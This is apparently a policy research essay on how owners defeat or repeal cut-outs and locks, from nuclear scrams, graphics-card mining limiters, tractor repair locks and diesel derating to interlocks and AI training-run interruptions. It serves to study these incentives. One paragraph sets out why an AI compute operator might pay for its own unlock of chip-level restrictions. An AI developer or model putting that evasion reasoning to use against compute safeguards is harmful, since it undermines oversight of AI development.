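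Canada's regulator counts only automatic trips, so operators there have no statistical reason to avoid a manual scram. They may even have a reason to scram manually just before the automatic system would, but that does little harm.

In the United States, about 37 percent of scrams from 1999 to 2008 were manual, judging from the NRC's automatic scram rate and NEI's totals. In NukeWorker's count since 2011, the share is 40 percent. If operators had become increasingly reluctant to scram by hand, automatic scrams should have made up a growing share of the total, but they didn't. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it misses cases where an operator hesitated and no scram followed.

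### Why other industries may find this hard to copy

Preventing a scram can save a reactor's owner enough money to pay for equipment such as a new feedwater controller. NukeWorker puts the average time to return to full power after a scram at about 11 days over the last five years. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million for each day it is shut down. INPO estimated in 1988 that the industry was saving $900 million a year from fewer scrams, better thermal efficiency and less radioactive waste.

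The same losses could also tempt owners to bypass the trips, but the NRC made that difficult. Owners have to report their scrams, inspectors follow up on them, and changing a trip requires a safety analysis. The easiest option left was to reduce the causes of scrams. INPO disputes part of this account. By its figures, automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988, and the decline began before the NRC took an interest in the indicator. But the NRC was already licensing the reactors and their trip systems, so even then an owner could not simply switch off a troublesome trip.

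Reactor owners could also learn from one another. The United States had about 100 reactors of a few basic designs, and their owners seldom competed for the same customers, so a company lost little by explaining how it had fixed a valve. A factory with one unusual machine has no similar operators to learn from, and a firm whose rivals use the same equipment may prefer to keep its improvements secret. Even with these advantages, the American nuclear industry took 18 years to reduce the median number of automatic scrams from 7.3 a year to zero.

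## How owners unlocked graphics cards, tractors and trains

Makers of graphics cards, tractors and trains have tried to restrict what owners do with their equipment, usually without inspectors like those at a nuclear plant. These locks mainly served the makers' commercial interests, so removing one was seldom dangerous. Most of the locks worked as intended, so the owners who removed them weren't reacting to false trips. These cases show how far people will go to defeat a device when it costs them money and they see no benefit in it.

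### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. A miner's computer makes enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays miners roughly in proportion to how many they make. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes each second.

Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that the RTX 3060, a gaming card due on sale on 25 February, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer control it, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and limit the hash rate, or mining speed. Engineers use the term "derating" for running a machine at reduced power instead of stopping it. Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, and it launched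 a separate line of processors for miners the same day. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limit applied only to Ethereum and coins with similar algorithms, so miners could avoid it by mining other coins.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would have to break only one driver to remove the Ethereum mining limiter from every RTX 3060. TechPowerUp quotes Nvidia's publicity director, Bryan Del Rizzo, as saying that the limiter did not rely on the driver alone, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software prevented anyone from removing it.

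Nvidia accidentally disabled the RTX 3060's mining limiter within three weeks. On 16 March, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that a test version of the driver let the card mine at full speed. Nvidia admitted that the driver contained code meant for internal development, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The handshake didn't stop this, presumably because the driver was genuine Nvidia software. Notebookcheck reports that the hash rate rose from 25 million guesses a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies stayed online.

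Nvidia couldn't take back the leaked driver, so it changed the new cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) explains that cards shipped from mid-May needed a newer driver with a revised limiter and would not run on the leaked one. Nvidia also put the limiter on nearly all the other cards in the series.

This time an outside company, NiceHash, had to break the limiter. Its mining software recovered part of the lost speed in August 2021 and all of it on most models in May 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Two models had a later version of the limiter, which NiceHash didn't break until 12 days later, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

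| Date | What happened | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia releases the faulty driver | Up to 100% |
| Mid-May 2021 | Cards with the revised limiter start shipping | About 50% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash partly unlocks them | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash fully unlocks most models | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash partly unlocks the last two models | 90% |

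### What the unlock was worth

The RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. A miner with 100 unlocked cards could make about 5 billion guesses a second. He would have needed 200 locked cards to match that, so unlocking saved him $32,900 at list price, plus the electricity for the extra cards. The partial unlock of August 2021 raised a locked card's output by 40 percent, and the full unlock raised it by another 43 percent.

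A miner only had to install a program to get these gains. Nobody was likely to catch him, and mining faster put nobody in danger. The effort, expected penalty and perceived danger in the simple incentive model were all close to zero, so even a small gain would have been enough to motivate him.

The people who wrote the unlocking software had a much harder job, but they only had to do it once. The Cryptonomist reports that NiceHash said it had freed computing power for "millions of people". That is an advertising claim, but the number of users was certainly large. If an unlock cost $1 million to develop and a million cards used it, the development cost was a dollar a card. The makers of mining programs also had a reason to hurry, because they were competing for users. Kryptex (2022) offered its users a full unlock on 8 May, a day after NiceHash. Its suppliers had either been close to the same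 solution or copied it very quickly.

Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* calls the outcome seemingly inevitable, but the limiter still slowed miners for a long time. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, when it adopted a way of confirming transactions that doesn't need graphics cards. Nvidia then dropped the limit from its drivers, since it no longer had a purpose and had lost most of its effect. Someone who started mining with a new card in mid-May 2021 would have run it at half speed for about three months, at 70 percent for nine and at full speed for four. The limiter would have cut the card's potential output by about a quarter over those 16 months. It also made the card less attractive to miners than an unlocked one for most of that time, so it did much of what Nvidia wanted even though it was eventually broken.

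### John Deere's repair software

Modern tractors and combine harvesters depend on electronic controllers, so some repairs need software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, alleged that John Deere made the only software capable of every electronic repair on its machines and gave it only to authorised dealers. A farmer might fit a new electronic part and then have to wait for a dealer to "pair" it with the machine. Dealers could also restart a machine after its emissions controls had shut it down.

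John Deere said that fewer than 2 percent of repairs involved reprogramming. About 25 of the more than 5,000 different parts in its latest combine required it, and the company argued that dealers had to do this work to maintain emissions and safety standards. But even a rare need for reprogramming can be expensive if it arises during harvest. DRG News (2025) quotes the FTC's complaint that the restrictions kept farmers from reliably planting, spraying and harvesting at the best times for yield. Suppose a farmer has $300,000 of ripe grain in the field and loses 1 percent of it to the weather each day. If he waits three days for a dealer, he loses about $9,000 on top of the repair bill.

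John Deere also had a commercial reason to keep the work with its dealers. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right-to-Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, the complaint cited internal documents in which the company saw the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. John Deere called the lawsuit baseless and later settled without admitting the allegations.

Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that the company's $99 million settlement of a separate lawsuit by farmers would cover between 26 and 53 percent of what they had been overcharged. The total overcharge would then be about $190 million to $380 million over eight years. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) puts the number of people covered at more than 200,000, so the average overcharge would be roughly $900 to $1,900 per person.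 These estimates don't include crops lost while a machine stood idle.

### Unofficial software and the law

From about 2017, some farmers got round the locks by buying unofficial copies of John Deere's software, much of it from Eastern Europe, through online forums. Nobody has a reliable count of how many did so, because farmers had good reason not to advertise it and a tractor repaired unofficially looks like any other.

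In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted software, even in a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in 2015 allowed owners of land vehicles, including tractors, to break these locks for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification. In 2018 the Librarian also allowed mechanics to do this work on an owner's behalf.

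The exemptions don't allow anyone to sell tools for breaking the locks. A farmer who knew how could legally unlock his own tractor, but a company that sold him a program to do it might be breaking the law, so the exemptions did little to make unlocking easier. They also don't excuse owners from other laws, such as those against removing emissions controls.

Farmers' groups tried to negotiate as well. John Deere had promised in earlier voluntary agreements to make parts and tools available, but 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the parts and tools were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than what dealers had. The agreements had few means of enforcement.

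The FTC sued John Deere in January 2025, and five states eventually joined the case. On 9 June 2025 the judge refused the company's request to rule in its favour without a trial. AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted?* describes a new repair program that the company offered owners for $195 per tractor, apparently in response to the lawsuit.

The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. For ten years, John Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) covers disabling and resetting "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair calls for it. Most of the tools were due immediately and most of the rest by 31 December 2026, though some functions for another company's engines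 depend on that company's approval. The order takes full legal force once the judge signs it, but John Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Dealers may not retaliate against owners who do their own repairs, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026).

The FTC's chairman, Ferguson, had voted against filing the lawsuit because he thought it disrupted settlement talks that might have helped farmers sooner (Ferguson, 2026). He may have been right, but the earlier promises had failed for lack of enforcement, and the new order requires regular reports to the FTC and the states.

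The farmers' own settlement was still awaiting final approval in late 2026, with a hearing set for 19 January 2027. In *John Deere Settlement* (2026), Farm Action objects that lawyers could take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave about $48 million, or $240 each if 200,000 people claimed.

So far, few farmers seem to use the official program. Tsai's page also quotes a WIRED report that the program had about a thousand daily users after a year and that John Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. Many owners may have wanted the right to repair their machines but rarely needed the software, which would fit the company's figure of 2 percent. Dealers or unofficial copies may have already met other owners' needs.

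### The trains that wouldn't start

Newag, a Polish company, makes electric trains called Impuls for the country's regional railways. In 2022 Koleje Dolnośląskie, the operator in Lower Silesia, sent four of them to SPS, an independent workshop, for maintenance. After the work the trains wouldn't start, and SPS could find no fault. Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023) reports that penalties for the delay reached 2 million zloty (€462,000). The operator decided that SPS didn't know how to service modern trains and sent them back to Newag, which charged an extra fee and found that they worked.

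SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security specialists, to find out what was wrong. According to RailTarget, the group got a train running just before the operator could have cancelled the workshop's contract, then spent several months investigating why the trains had stopped. The group said it had found code containing the coordinates of workshops in Poland. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* describes an alleged rule that kept a train from starting again after it had spent ten days at a competitor's workshop. Trains allegedly also stopped after travelling a million kilometres, according to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* adds that replacing certain parts without an approved serial number could also stop a train.

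If these allegations are true, the lock was effective largely because nobody knew it existed. The operator mistook a deliberate stop for a fault and blamed the workshop. Miners and farmers, by contrast, knew their equipment was restricted and could look for a way round it. SPS paid for an investigation only because it was losing several thousand zloty a day and was about to lose the contract.

Newag denies the allegations. RailTarget reports that the company at first attributed the stops to a "safety system", although 20,000 pages of documentation contained no mention of one. Newag (2025) says it can't be responsible for faults caused by unauthorised interference with the control systems, and accuses SPS and Dragon Sector of endangering passengers. Dragon Sector can't have caused the original failures, because SPS hired the group after the trains had stopped. Newag could still blame SPS's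 own work, but that wouldn't explain why trains had code containing workshop locations, if Dragon Sector described the code correctly.

The safety argument deserves more weight. An outsider who restarts a train without understanding its control system might disable something that protects passengers. Newag also complains that the hackers publicly explained how to get into controllers that other manufacturers use. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that the company demanded that the trains Dragon Sector had worked on be withdrawn. But according to mjd.id.au (2024), Newag acknowledged in its copyright lawsuit that the hackers had not modified the software in the trains' controllers, which makes it less clear how their repairs would be dangerous.

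That lawsuit, in which Newag sought nearly 6 million zloty from SPS and members of Dragon Sector, had its first hearing on 28 August 2024. By 2025 Newag had brought two lawsuits, for the equivalent of $1.7 million and $1.36 million, according to Techdirt. SPS planned its own claim for an apology and compensation for the time the trains had stood idle. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* reports that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors also took up the case.

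Public bodies have continued to buy the trains despite the dispute. In January 2026 the region of Lesser Poland ordered seven more for 382.6 million zloty, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). That is about 55 million zloty each, so a buyer might well risk an expensive servicing dispute if the train was otherwise the best offer.

### Who could share a solution

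| | Nvidia's limiter | John Deere's locks | Newag's alleged locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What unlocking gained | Up to twice the mining output | Quicker and cheaper repairs | Trains back in service, no more penalties |
| Who did it | A few makers of mining software | Users of unofficial software, then regulators and courts | Specialists hired by a workshop |
| How many were affected | Probably millions of cards | More than 200,000 customers | 11 trains, according to Railway Technology |
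| Did one solution unlock everything? | Nearly everything, after a year | Only the 2026 settlement came close | Unclear |

Nvidia had far more engineers than NiceHash, but it had to keep every driver secure on every card, while its opponents needed to find only one workaround they could share. Newag faced a much smaller group, which had no mass market to pay for its work. But only 11 trains were in dispute, so the specialists could have examined each one separately. SPS had already lost 2 million zloty, so a workaround for even a few trains was worth a lot to it.

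The makers also differed in whom they could punish. Newag knew who had unlocked its trains and sued them. Nvidia could identify NiceHash but had no practical way to pursue everyone who ran the program. Suing an unlock's developers may deter other developers, but it can't remove the software from the millions of people who already have it.

Owners' views of the locks also mattered, though these cases don't show how much. Nvidia's limiter helped gamers by making their cards less attractive to miners, so most gamers had no reason to remove it. Farmers felt entitled to repair machines they had paid for, and enough voters and officials agreed that the rules changed. Koleje Dolnośląskie at first trusted the manufacturer and blamed the workshop, so it did not try to unlock anything.

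People may be more reluctant to disable a device that protects others than one that protects a manufacturer's sales. The graphics card limiter had no safety purpose, so the miners' behaviour probably overstates how readily people would defeat a real safeguard. John Deere and Newag both appealed to safety, but many owners didn't believe them. An owner who finds that a supposed safety feature is really a commercial lock has less reason to believe the next safety claim.

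An AI compute operator, a company that runs large numbers of AI chips, is like a railway in that it is easy to identify, has contracts with its supplier, and has employees who might report it. But like a crowd of miners, it may have a great many nearly identical devices. If it owns 100,000 chips, it could spend $1 million on an unlock for only $10 a chip, without waiting for anyone to publish one. A miner who unlocked a card had little to lose except the card, but a company that needs more chips from the same supplier would have to consider what happens if the supplier finds out.

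## When the law requires a cut-out in cars and diesel engines

Governments sometimes require vehicles to have a cut-out, a device that stops or slows them. Owners who dislike the device can disable it, as cryptocurrency miners did with Nvidia's limiter, or ask politicians to abolish the requirement. American motorists got the seat-belt interlock requirement abolished in 1974, and truckers and farmers may soon do the same with the requirement for a system that slows diesel engines.

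### The car that wouldn't start

Few Americans wore seat belts around 1970. In cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years, 9 to 16 percent of drivers wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6 percent wore both lap and shoulder belts, according to the National Academies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, wanted air bags or other protection that works without the driver's help. In the meantime, it tried to make people buckle up.

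The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes NHTSA's two attempts to get people to wear seat belts. From January 1972, most new cars had a light and a buzzer that came on for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it. From August 1973, new cars had to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the belt at each occupied front seat was fastened, or at least pulled out more than four inches. People also had to sit down before fastening the belt, so leaving it permanently buckled no longer worked.

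The interlock stopped drivers who were in little danger, such as those who wanted to idle the engine or move the car a few yards. A weight-sensitive seat sensor can also register a dog or a heavy bag of shopping as an unbelted passenger. The surveys of the time measured belt use, not false stops, so we don't know how often they happened.

The interlock greatly increased belt use. A 1975 study of traffic in six urban areas found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. NHTSA's survey of 19 cities put the figures at 67 and 28 percent. If the two groups of drivers were otherwise alike, about half of those who would have driven unbelted buckled up because of the interlock.

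The remaining third or more were driving unbelted in cars designed to prevent it. Some had disconnected the interlock, and others could have pulled the belt out a few inches or unbuckled it after starting the car. NHTSA found that the gain shrank as more drivers disconnected or bypassed the device.

Before requiring the interlock, NHTSA had apparently paid for only one study of it, in rental cars. Drivers wore seat belts on 56 percent of trips with an interlock, about 50 percent with a buzzer and 23 percent with neither. In both the interlock and buzzer groups, a third of drivers said they would disconnect the device in their own car. An earlier study of privately owned cars had found no clear benefit from the buzzer. The results may differ because people are less willing to tamper with a rented car. A trial on borrowed equipment can make a device look more effective than it would be on equipment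 people own.

### Fourteen months to repeal

Congress received many complaints and ended the requirement in October 1974, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*. It also barred NHTSA from requiring a continuous buzzer. From February 1975, new cars needed only a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds.

The device that Congress replaced with the new reminder had roughly doubled belt use. When NHTSA tested the reminder in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with it wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

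Repeal left the interlocks in cars already on the road. A later federal survey, reported in Automotive Fleet, found that overall belt use had fallen from 25 percent to about 20 percent in three years. Belt use was still higher in cars from 1974 and 1975 because of the interlock, although many owners had disconnected it.

The ban, which was still in force in 2004 according to the National Academies, also kept NHTSA from requiring a better version. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80 percent of participants in more recent IIHS research found an interlock on the gearshift acceptable, but only 32 percent favoured one on the ignition. A gearshift interlock lets an unbelted driver start the engine and warm up the car.

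By the early 2000s, national belt use had reached 75 percent, largely because states had passed laws requiring people to wear belts. It averaged 80 percent in places where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69 percent elsewhere. Americans had rejected the interlock but came to accept laws enforced by fines, though by then belts were more comfortable and more people believed in them. The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's failure partly on its hasty introduction to a public that wasn't yet convinced belts were worth wearing.

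### Why diesel engines slow themselves down

Most modern diesel trucks clean their exhaust by spraying it with diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of urea in water. A catalyst then uses the urea to convert nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma, into less harmful substances. The driver has to refill the fluid tank, but the engine runs well without the fluid.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets American emission standards, foresaw this problem in 2001 and advised manufacturers to use a different technology, but they chose the fluid. EPA then expected them to give drivers a reason to refill the tank, so they designed engines to warn the driver and then slow down, or derate, if the fluid ran out, was too weak or didn't reach the exhaust.

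NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which several environmental groups signed, says that a $3.50 gallon of fluid cleans the exhaust from about 50 gallons of diesel. A truck driven 100,000 miles a year at 6.5 miles per gallon would need about $1,100 of fluid annually. Without derating, an owner could save that money by ignoring a warning light.

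The California Air Resources Board (2026), the state's air-quality regulator, estimates that a truck without working exhaust treatment emits about as much nitrogen oxide as 100 trucks that comply. At that rate, the fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions would roughly double if just 1 percent of its trucks lacked working treatment.

### When the sensor is at fault

Until recently, a truck could be limited to 5 mph four hours after its system detected a fault. An EPA official quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Why the EPA needs to hear from the motorcoach industry* said a vehicle limited this way generally had to be towed. She also said many commenters had blamed the derating on problems unrelated to whether the truck had good fluid.

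A failed sensor can derate an engine that has plenty of fluid and clean exhaust, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). In 2021 a sensor error caused failures across all makes and led to an industry-wide recall. In a survey by the California regulator, which NRDC cites, failed sensors caused 37 percent of derating events. This is a share of all derating, so it doesn't measure how often a typical truck derates falsely. If an engine derated once every two years, for example, a failed sensor would be the cause about once every five and a half years.

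One of the least reliable parts is the sensor that checks the fluid's quality, according to a manufacturers' association cited in EPA's *DEF Quality Monitoring Using Alternate Sensor Technologies* (2026). Bubbles in the tank can distort its readings. EPA told manufacturers that they could instead measure nitrogen oxides before and after the catalyst, since a smaller drop than expected may mean the fluid is weak. This method works only while the system is spraying fluid, which usually requires exhaust hotter than 190 °C, and neither method works when the fluid is frozen.

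EPA also generally expects the system to determine within an hour whether the fluid is good. If conditions don't allow that, the system should keep checking and not automatically report a fault. A furnace valve that shuts when its wire breaks does the opposite. EPA's choice prevents some false derating but lets some trucks run longer on bad fluid. That is easier to justify than it would be in a furnace, because an extra hour of exhaust won't cause an explosion.

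### Deleted emission controls

Using evidence from about five years of investigations, EPA (2020) estimated that owners had completely removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in a decade. That is about 15 percent of the diesel trucks originally certified with such controls, according to DieselNet. Owners usually install software, known as a "tune", and hardware that replaces the missing parts.

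The true number is probably higher, because EPA counted only certain pickups in cases it had investigated. An EPA official called the figure "the floor" in The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. EPA (2023) reports a staff member's estimate that up to 40 percent of all diesel trucks could have been tampered with, once other vehicles, partial tampering and undiscovered sellers are included.

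Owners may tamper to avoid false derating, but also to get more power or better fuel economy, or to avoid paying for fluid and repairs. EPA based its estimate on evidence such as sales records and inspections, which can show that someone bought a tune but not why. NRDC complains that EPA has no data separating these motives, and the complaint seems justified. A full removal also takes out all the emissions controls at once, so a farmer tired of false derating and a driver who wanted a faster pickup would end up with much the same truck.

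Records of when owners tampered could help show why they did it. Owners who want more power have no reason to wait, whereas those fed up with failing sensors would tend to act after a derating event or once the warranty had expired. If most owners deleted the controls on nearly new trucks with no history of faults, better sensors would do little to stop them. Without such records, the 550,000 trucks are good evidence that owners will defeat a required device on a large scale, but they only weakly support the claim that false trips are the cause.

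### From four hours to no limit

EPA has relaxed derating in several steps. The table shows the final limit for a long-distance truck. The figures for August 2025 come from Overdrive's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks*.

| Rule or proposal | Vehicles | Final speed limit | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guidance | Trucks built under it | 5 mph | After 4 hours |
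| 2023 rule | New trucks from model year 2027 | 25 mph | After 164 hours of driving |
| August 2025 guidance | Existing trucks, through new software | 25 mph | After 8,400 miles or 160 hours |
| July 2026 proposal | New trucks | None required | Never |

With 160 hours, a driver can usually finish the trip and find a workshop, so a false derating event is far less disruptive than it was. The software was available for more than a million engines by July 2026, according to an EPA timeline (2026).

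Under the July 2026 proposal, drivers would get only warnings, including a continuous light and sounds lasting 90 seconds, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. EPA also proposed the change for new farm and construction machines and asked whether to extend it to vehicles already in use. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

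EPA argues that fluid is now easy to find, so most remaining derating will come from faults the driver can't easily fix. It also thinks drivers might tamper less if they were less frustrated. NRDC replies that faulty fluid-quality sensors are no reason to stop derating trucks whose fluid tanks are empty, and that EPA should first find out whether the milder 2023 schedule works. NRDC also expects the proposal's shorter warranties to give manufacturers less reason to build durable sensors.

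EPA cites two studies of audible seat-belt reminders to support replacing derating with warnings. The comparison is weak, as EPA partly concedes. Wearing a seat belt is free and protects the person who hears the chime, whereas diesel exhaust fluid costs money and mostly protects other people. The brief chime of 1975 also shows that a reminder can be too mild to have any effect.

The dispute depends on how owners will behave, and EPA admits it can't predict whether emissions will rise or fall. The California regulator assumes that the share of trucks with disabled exhaust treatment would increase from 2 to 4.4 percent. If each of these trucks pollutes as much as 100 others, the fleet's emissions would rise by about 80 percent. If EPA is right that frustration leads owners to disable the treatment, and the share instead falls to 1 percent, emissions would drop by a third. EPA hasn't published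 the warranty data that might show how common false derating is.

Some trucks may still derate. Many manufacturers also slow an engine to protect it when a pump or sensor fails, according to the California Air Resources Board, and the proposal wouldn't forbid that.

### Repeal as a form of defeat

The repeal or weakening of an interlock requirement rarely appears in accident reports, because investigators look for safeguards that should have worked. If a driver died unbelted in a 1976 car, the investigator would not have found a disconnected interlock, because the car never had one. Counting disconnected interlocks to judge what became of the device would therefore have missed every car built without it.

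Repeal also spares individual owners the effort and risk of disabling the device themselves. An owner who deletes his emission controls has to buy a tune and may face a fine, but writing to Congress is legal and takes little effort. One complaint achieves little, so repeal usually requires many people with the same grievance. The seat-belt interlock quickly created such a group because it bothered millions of motorists every day. Derating affected fewer people, but a farmer who loses a day of harvest has a strong reason to complain, and farmers and truckers have organisations to speak for them.

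Politicians can weaken a device without changing the rule that requires it. EPA and the Justice Department have taken steps to limit federal enforcement against tampering, according to Van Ness Feldman. This lowers the expected penalty in the simple incentive model. The Diesel Truck Liberation Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. It would stop federal agencies from requiring emission controls and protect people already prosecuted for tampering with them, according to CCJ's *EPA strikes DEF sensor requirement, seeks to end derates over fluid quality*.

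False trips can give campaigns against a mandatory cut-out their best argument, even when many supporters mainly want to save money or dislike being told what to do. The seat-belt interlock might have been repealed even if a dog on the passenger seat had never triggered it, because people were most annoyed when it worked as intended and kept them from starting the car unbelted.

### Interlocks for convicted drivers

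The alcohol interlock has lasted much longer. It keeps a car from starting until the driver blows into a tube and the device finds little or no alcohol. Since the 1980s, American states have ordered drivers convicted of drunk driving to install one. Research has generally found that these drivers reoffend much less while they have the interlock, but that most of the benefit disappears after it is removed.

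Drivers can try to get round an alcohol interlock by asking a sober friend to blow or by taking another car. To deter the first, many interlocks require further tests during the journey, and some photograph the person blowing. Interlocks also record the results for the authorities, so drivers who tamper with one risk losing their licence. After a false reading, for instance from mouthwash, the driver can usually wait a few minutes and try again.

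The interlock also affects few people, and the public has little sympathy for them. If it wrongly blocked one start in 10,000 and each car started three times a day, 100,000 convicted drivers would face a total of 30 false stops a day. Requiring the device in 100 million cars would cause 30,000 a day, mostly affecting people who had never driven drunk and who could vote against the lawmakers responsible.

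## What an interruption costs an AI training run

A false reading on an alcohol interlock usually delays a driver by a few minutes, while a false halt in a large AI training run could leave 100,000 chips idle, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour. But faulty hardware already interrupts these runs every few hours, and operators have become good at restarting them. We have to compare a false halt with these ordinary failures to judge how much it would bother an operator.

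### Why one failed chip stops the others

A company that trains a large model divides the work among thousands of chips. In each training step, groups of chips process different batches of data and calculate how the model should change. They then combine their results and all apply the same change, so every copy of the model stays identical. No chip can start the next step until it has the combined result, so if one chip fails, the rest have to wait.

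Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, showed on a small scale that one failure can stop a whole training run. They crashed one worker in a cluster of eight chips. Training stopped completely in six of the arrangements they tried, but continued in two looser ones, in which chips don't wait for all the others. Most large runs still use synchronised training, because looser methods can make the model learn less from each step.

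To recover, the operator returns to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run. The failure then costs:

- the work done since that checkpoint
- the time it takes to notice the failure
- the time it takes to replace the faulty machine, reconnect the chips and load the checkpoint.

This time is lost on every chip in the run, not just the faulty one. A ten-minute stop on 100,000 chips wastes as much computing as leaving one chip idle for almost two years.

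### The record since 2024

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Its effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent making useful progress, was still over 90 percent, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026).

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, did better. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* up to 97 percent effective training time for a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Their system, ByteRobust, checks machines every few seconds, keeps spare machines ready and stores checkpoints in the memory of other machines. It handled 175 incidents during the run, 20 of them deliberate restarts to change the code or data.

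*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), Meta's next report, gives a measured effective time of 95 to 97 percent for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. For 100,000 chips, Meta's engineers estimated that a failure would occur every 18 minutes, and they found in trials that a full restart could take ten minutes. That would leave eight productive minutes out of every 18, or 44 percent.

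Their remedy is to divide the chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group has to restart, and the other 11 carry on after a short pause. If the pause lasts three minutes and the repair takes ten, the effective training time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent.

This figure is also a projection. The engineers tested the method once, on about 98,000 chips, by deliberately shutting down a group. Training stalled for about three minutes, and for roughly another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. With both stalls included, the same calculation gives about 72 percent. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the delay to two problems they believe they have solved. That would cut the total to about three minutes, but they had not yet repeated the test.

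The 18-minute estimate may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 50 minutes if each server holds eight chips. Even with ordinary ten-minute restarts, it would spend 80 percent of its time training.

Newer reports from smaller companies make the estimate look more reasonable. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, covers a training run on 480 chips. The run stopped abnormally 23 times. Each stop destroyed 59 minutes of work on average, and reloading took another 33 minutes.

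The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, describes 103 recoveries in a 21.9-day run on 6,144 chips. Effective training time was 77 percent overall, or about 83 percent excluding the 1.7 days when Reflection used the chips for other purposes. It reached 92 percent in the last 3.4 days, after engineers adjusted the alert thresholds, the checkpoint frequency and the hardware checks.

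Reflection also measured a slowdown that effective training time doesn't count. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step. The run then made progress at reduced speed for another 34 minutes before the chips got back to 90 percent of their usual speed. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had returned to full speed.

| Run | Chips | Chip-hours per interruption | Effective training time |
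|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 50,000 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 120,000 | Up to 97% |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Lablup | 480 | 27,000 | Not reported |
| Reflection | 6,144 | 29,000 | 77% |

The third column is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, divided by the number of interruptions. The companies count interruptions differently, so the comparison is rough. At these rates, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 16 to 72 minutes.

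### How often to save a checkpoint

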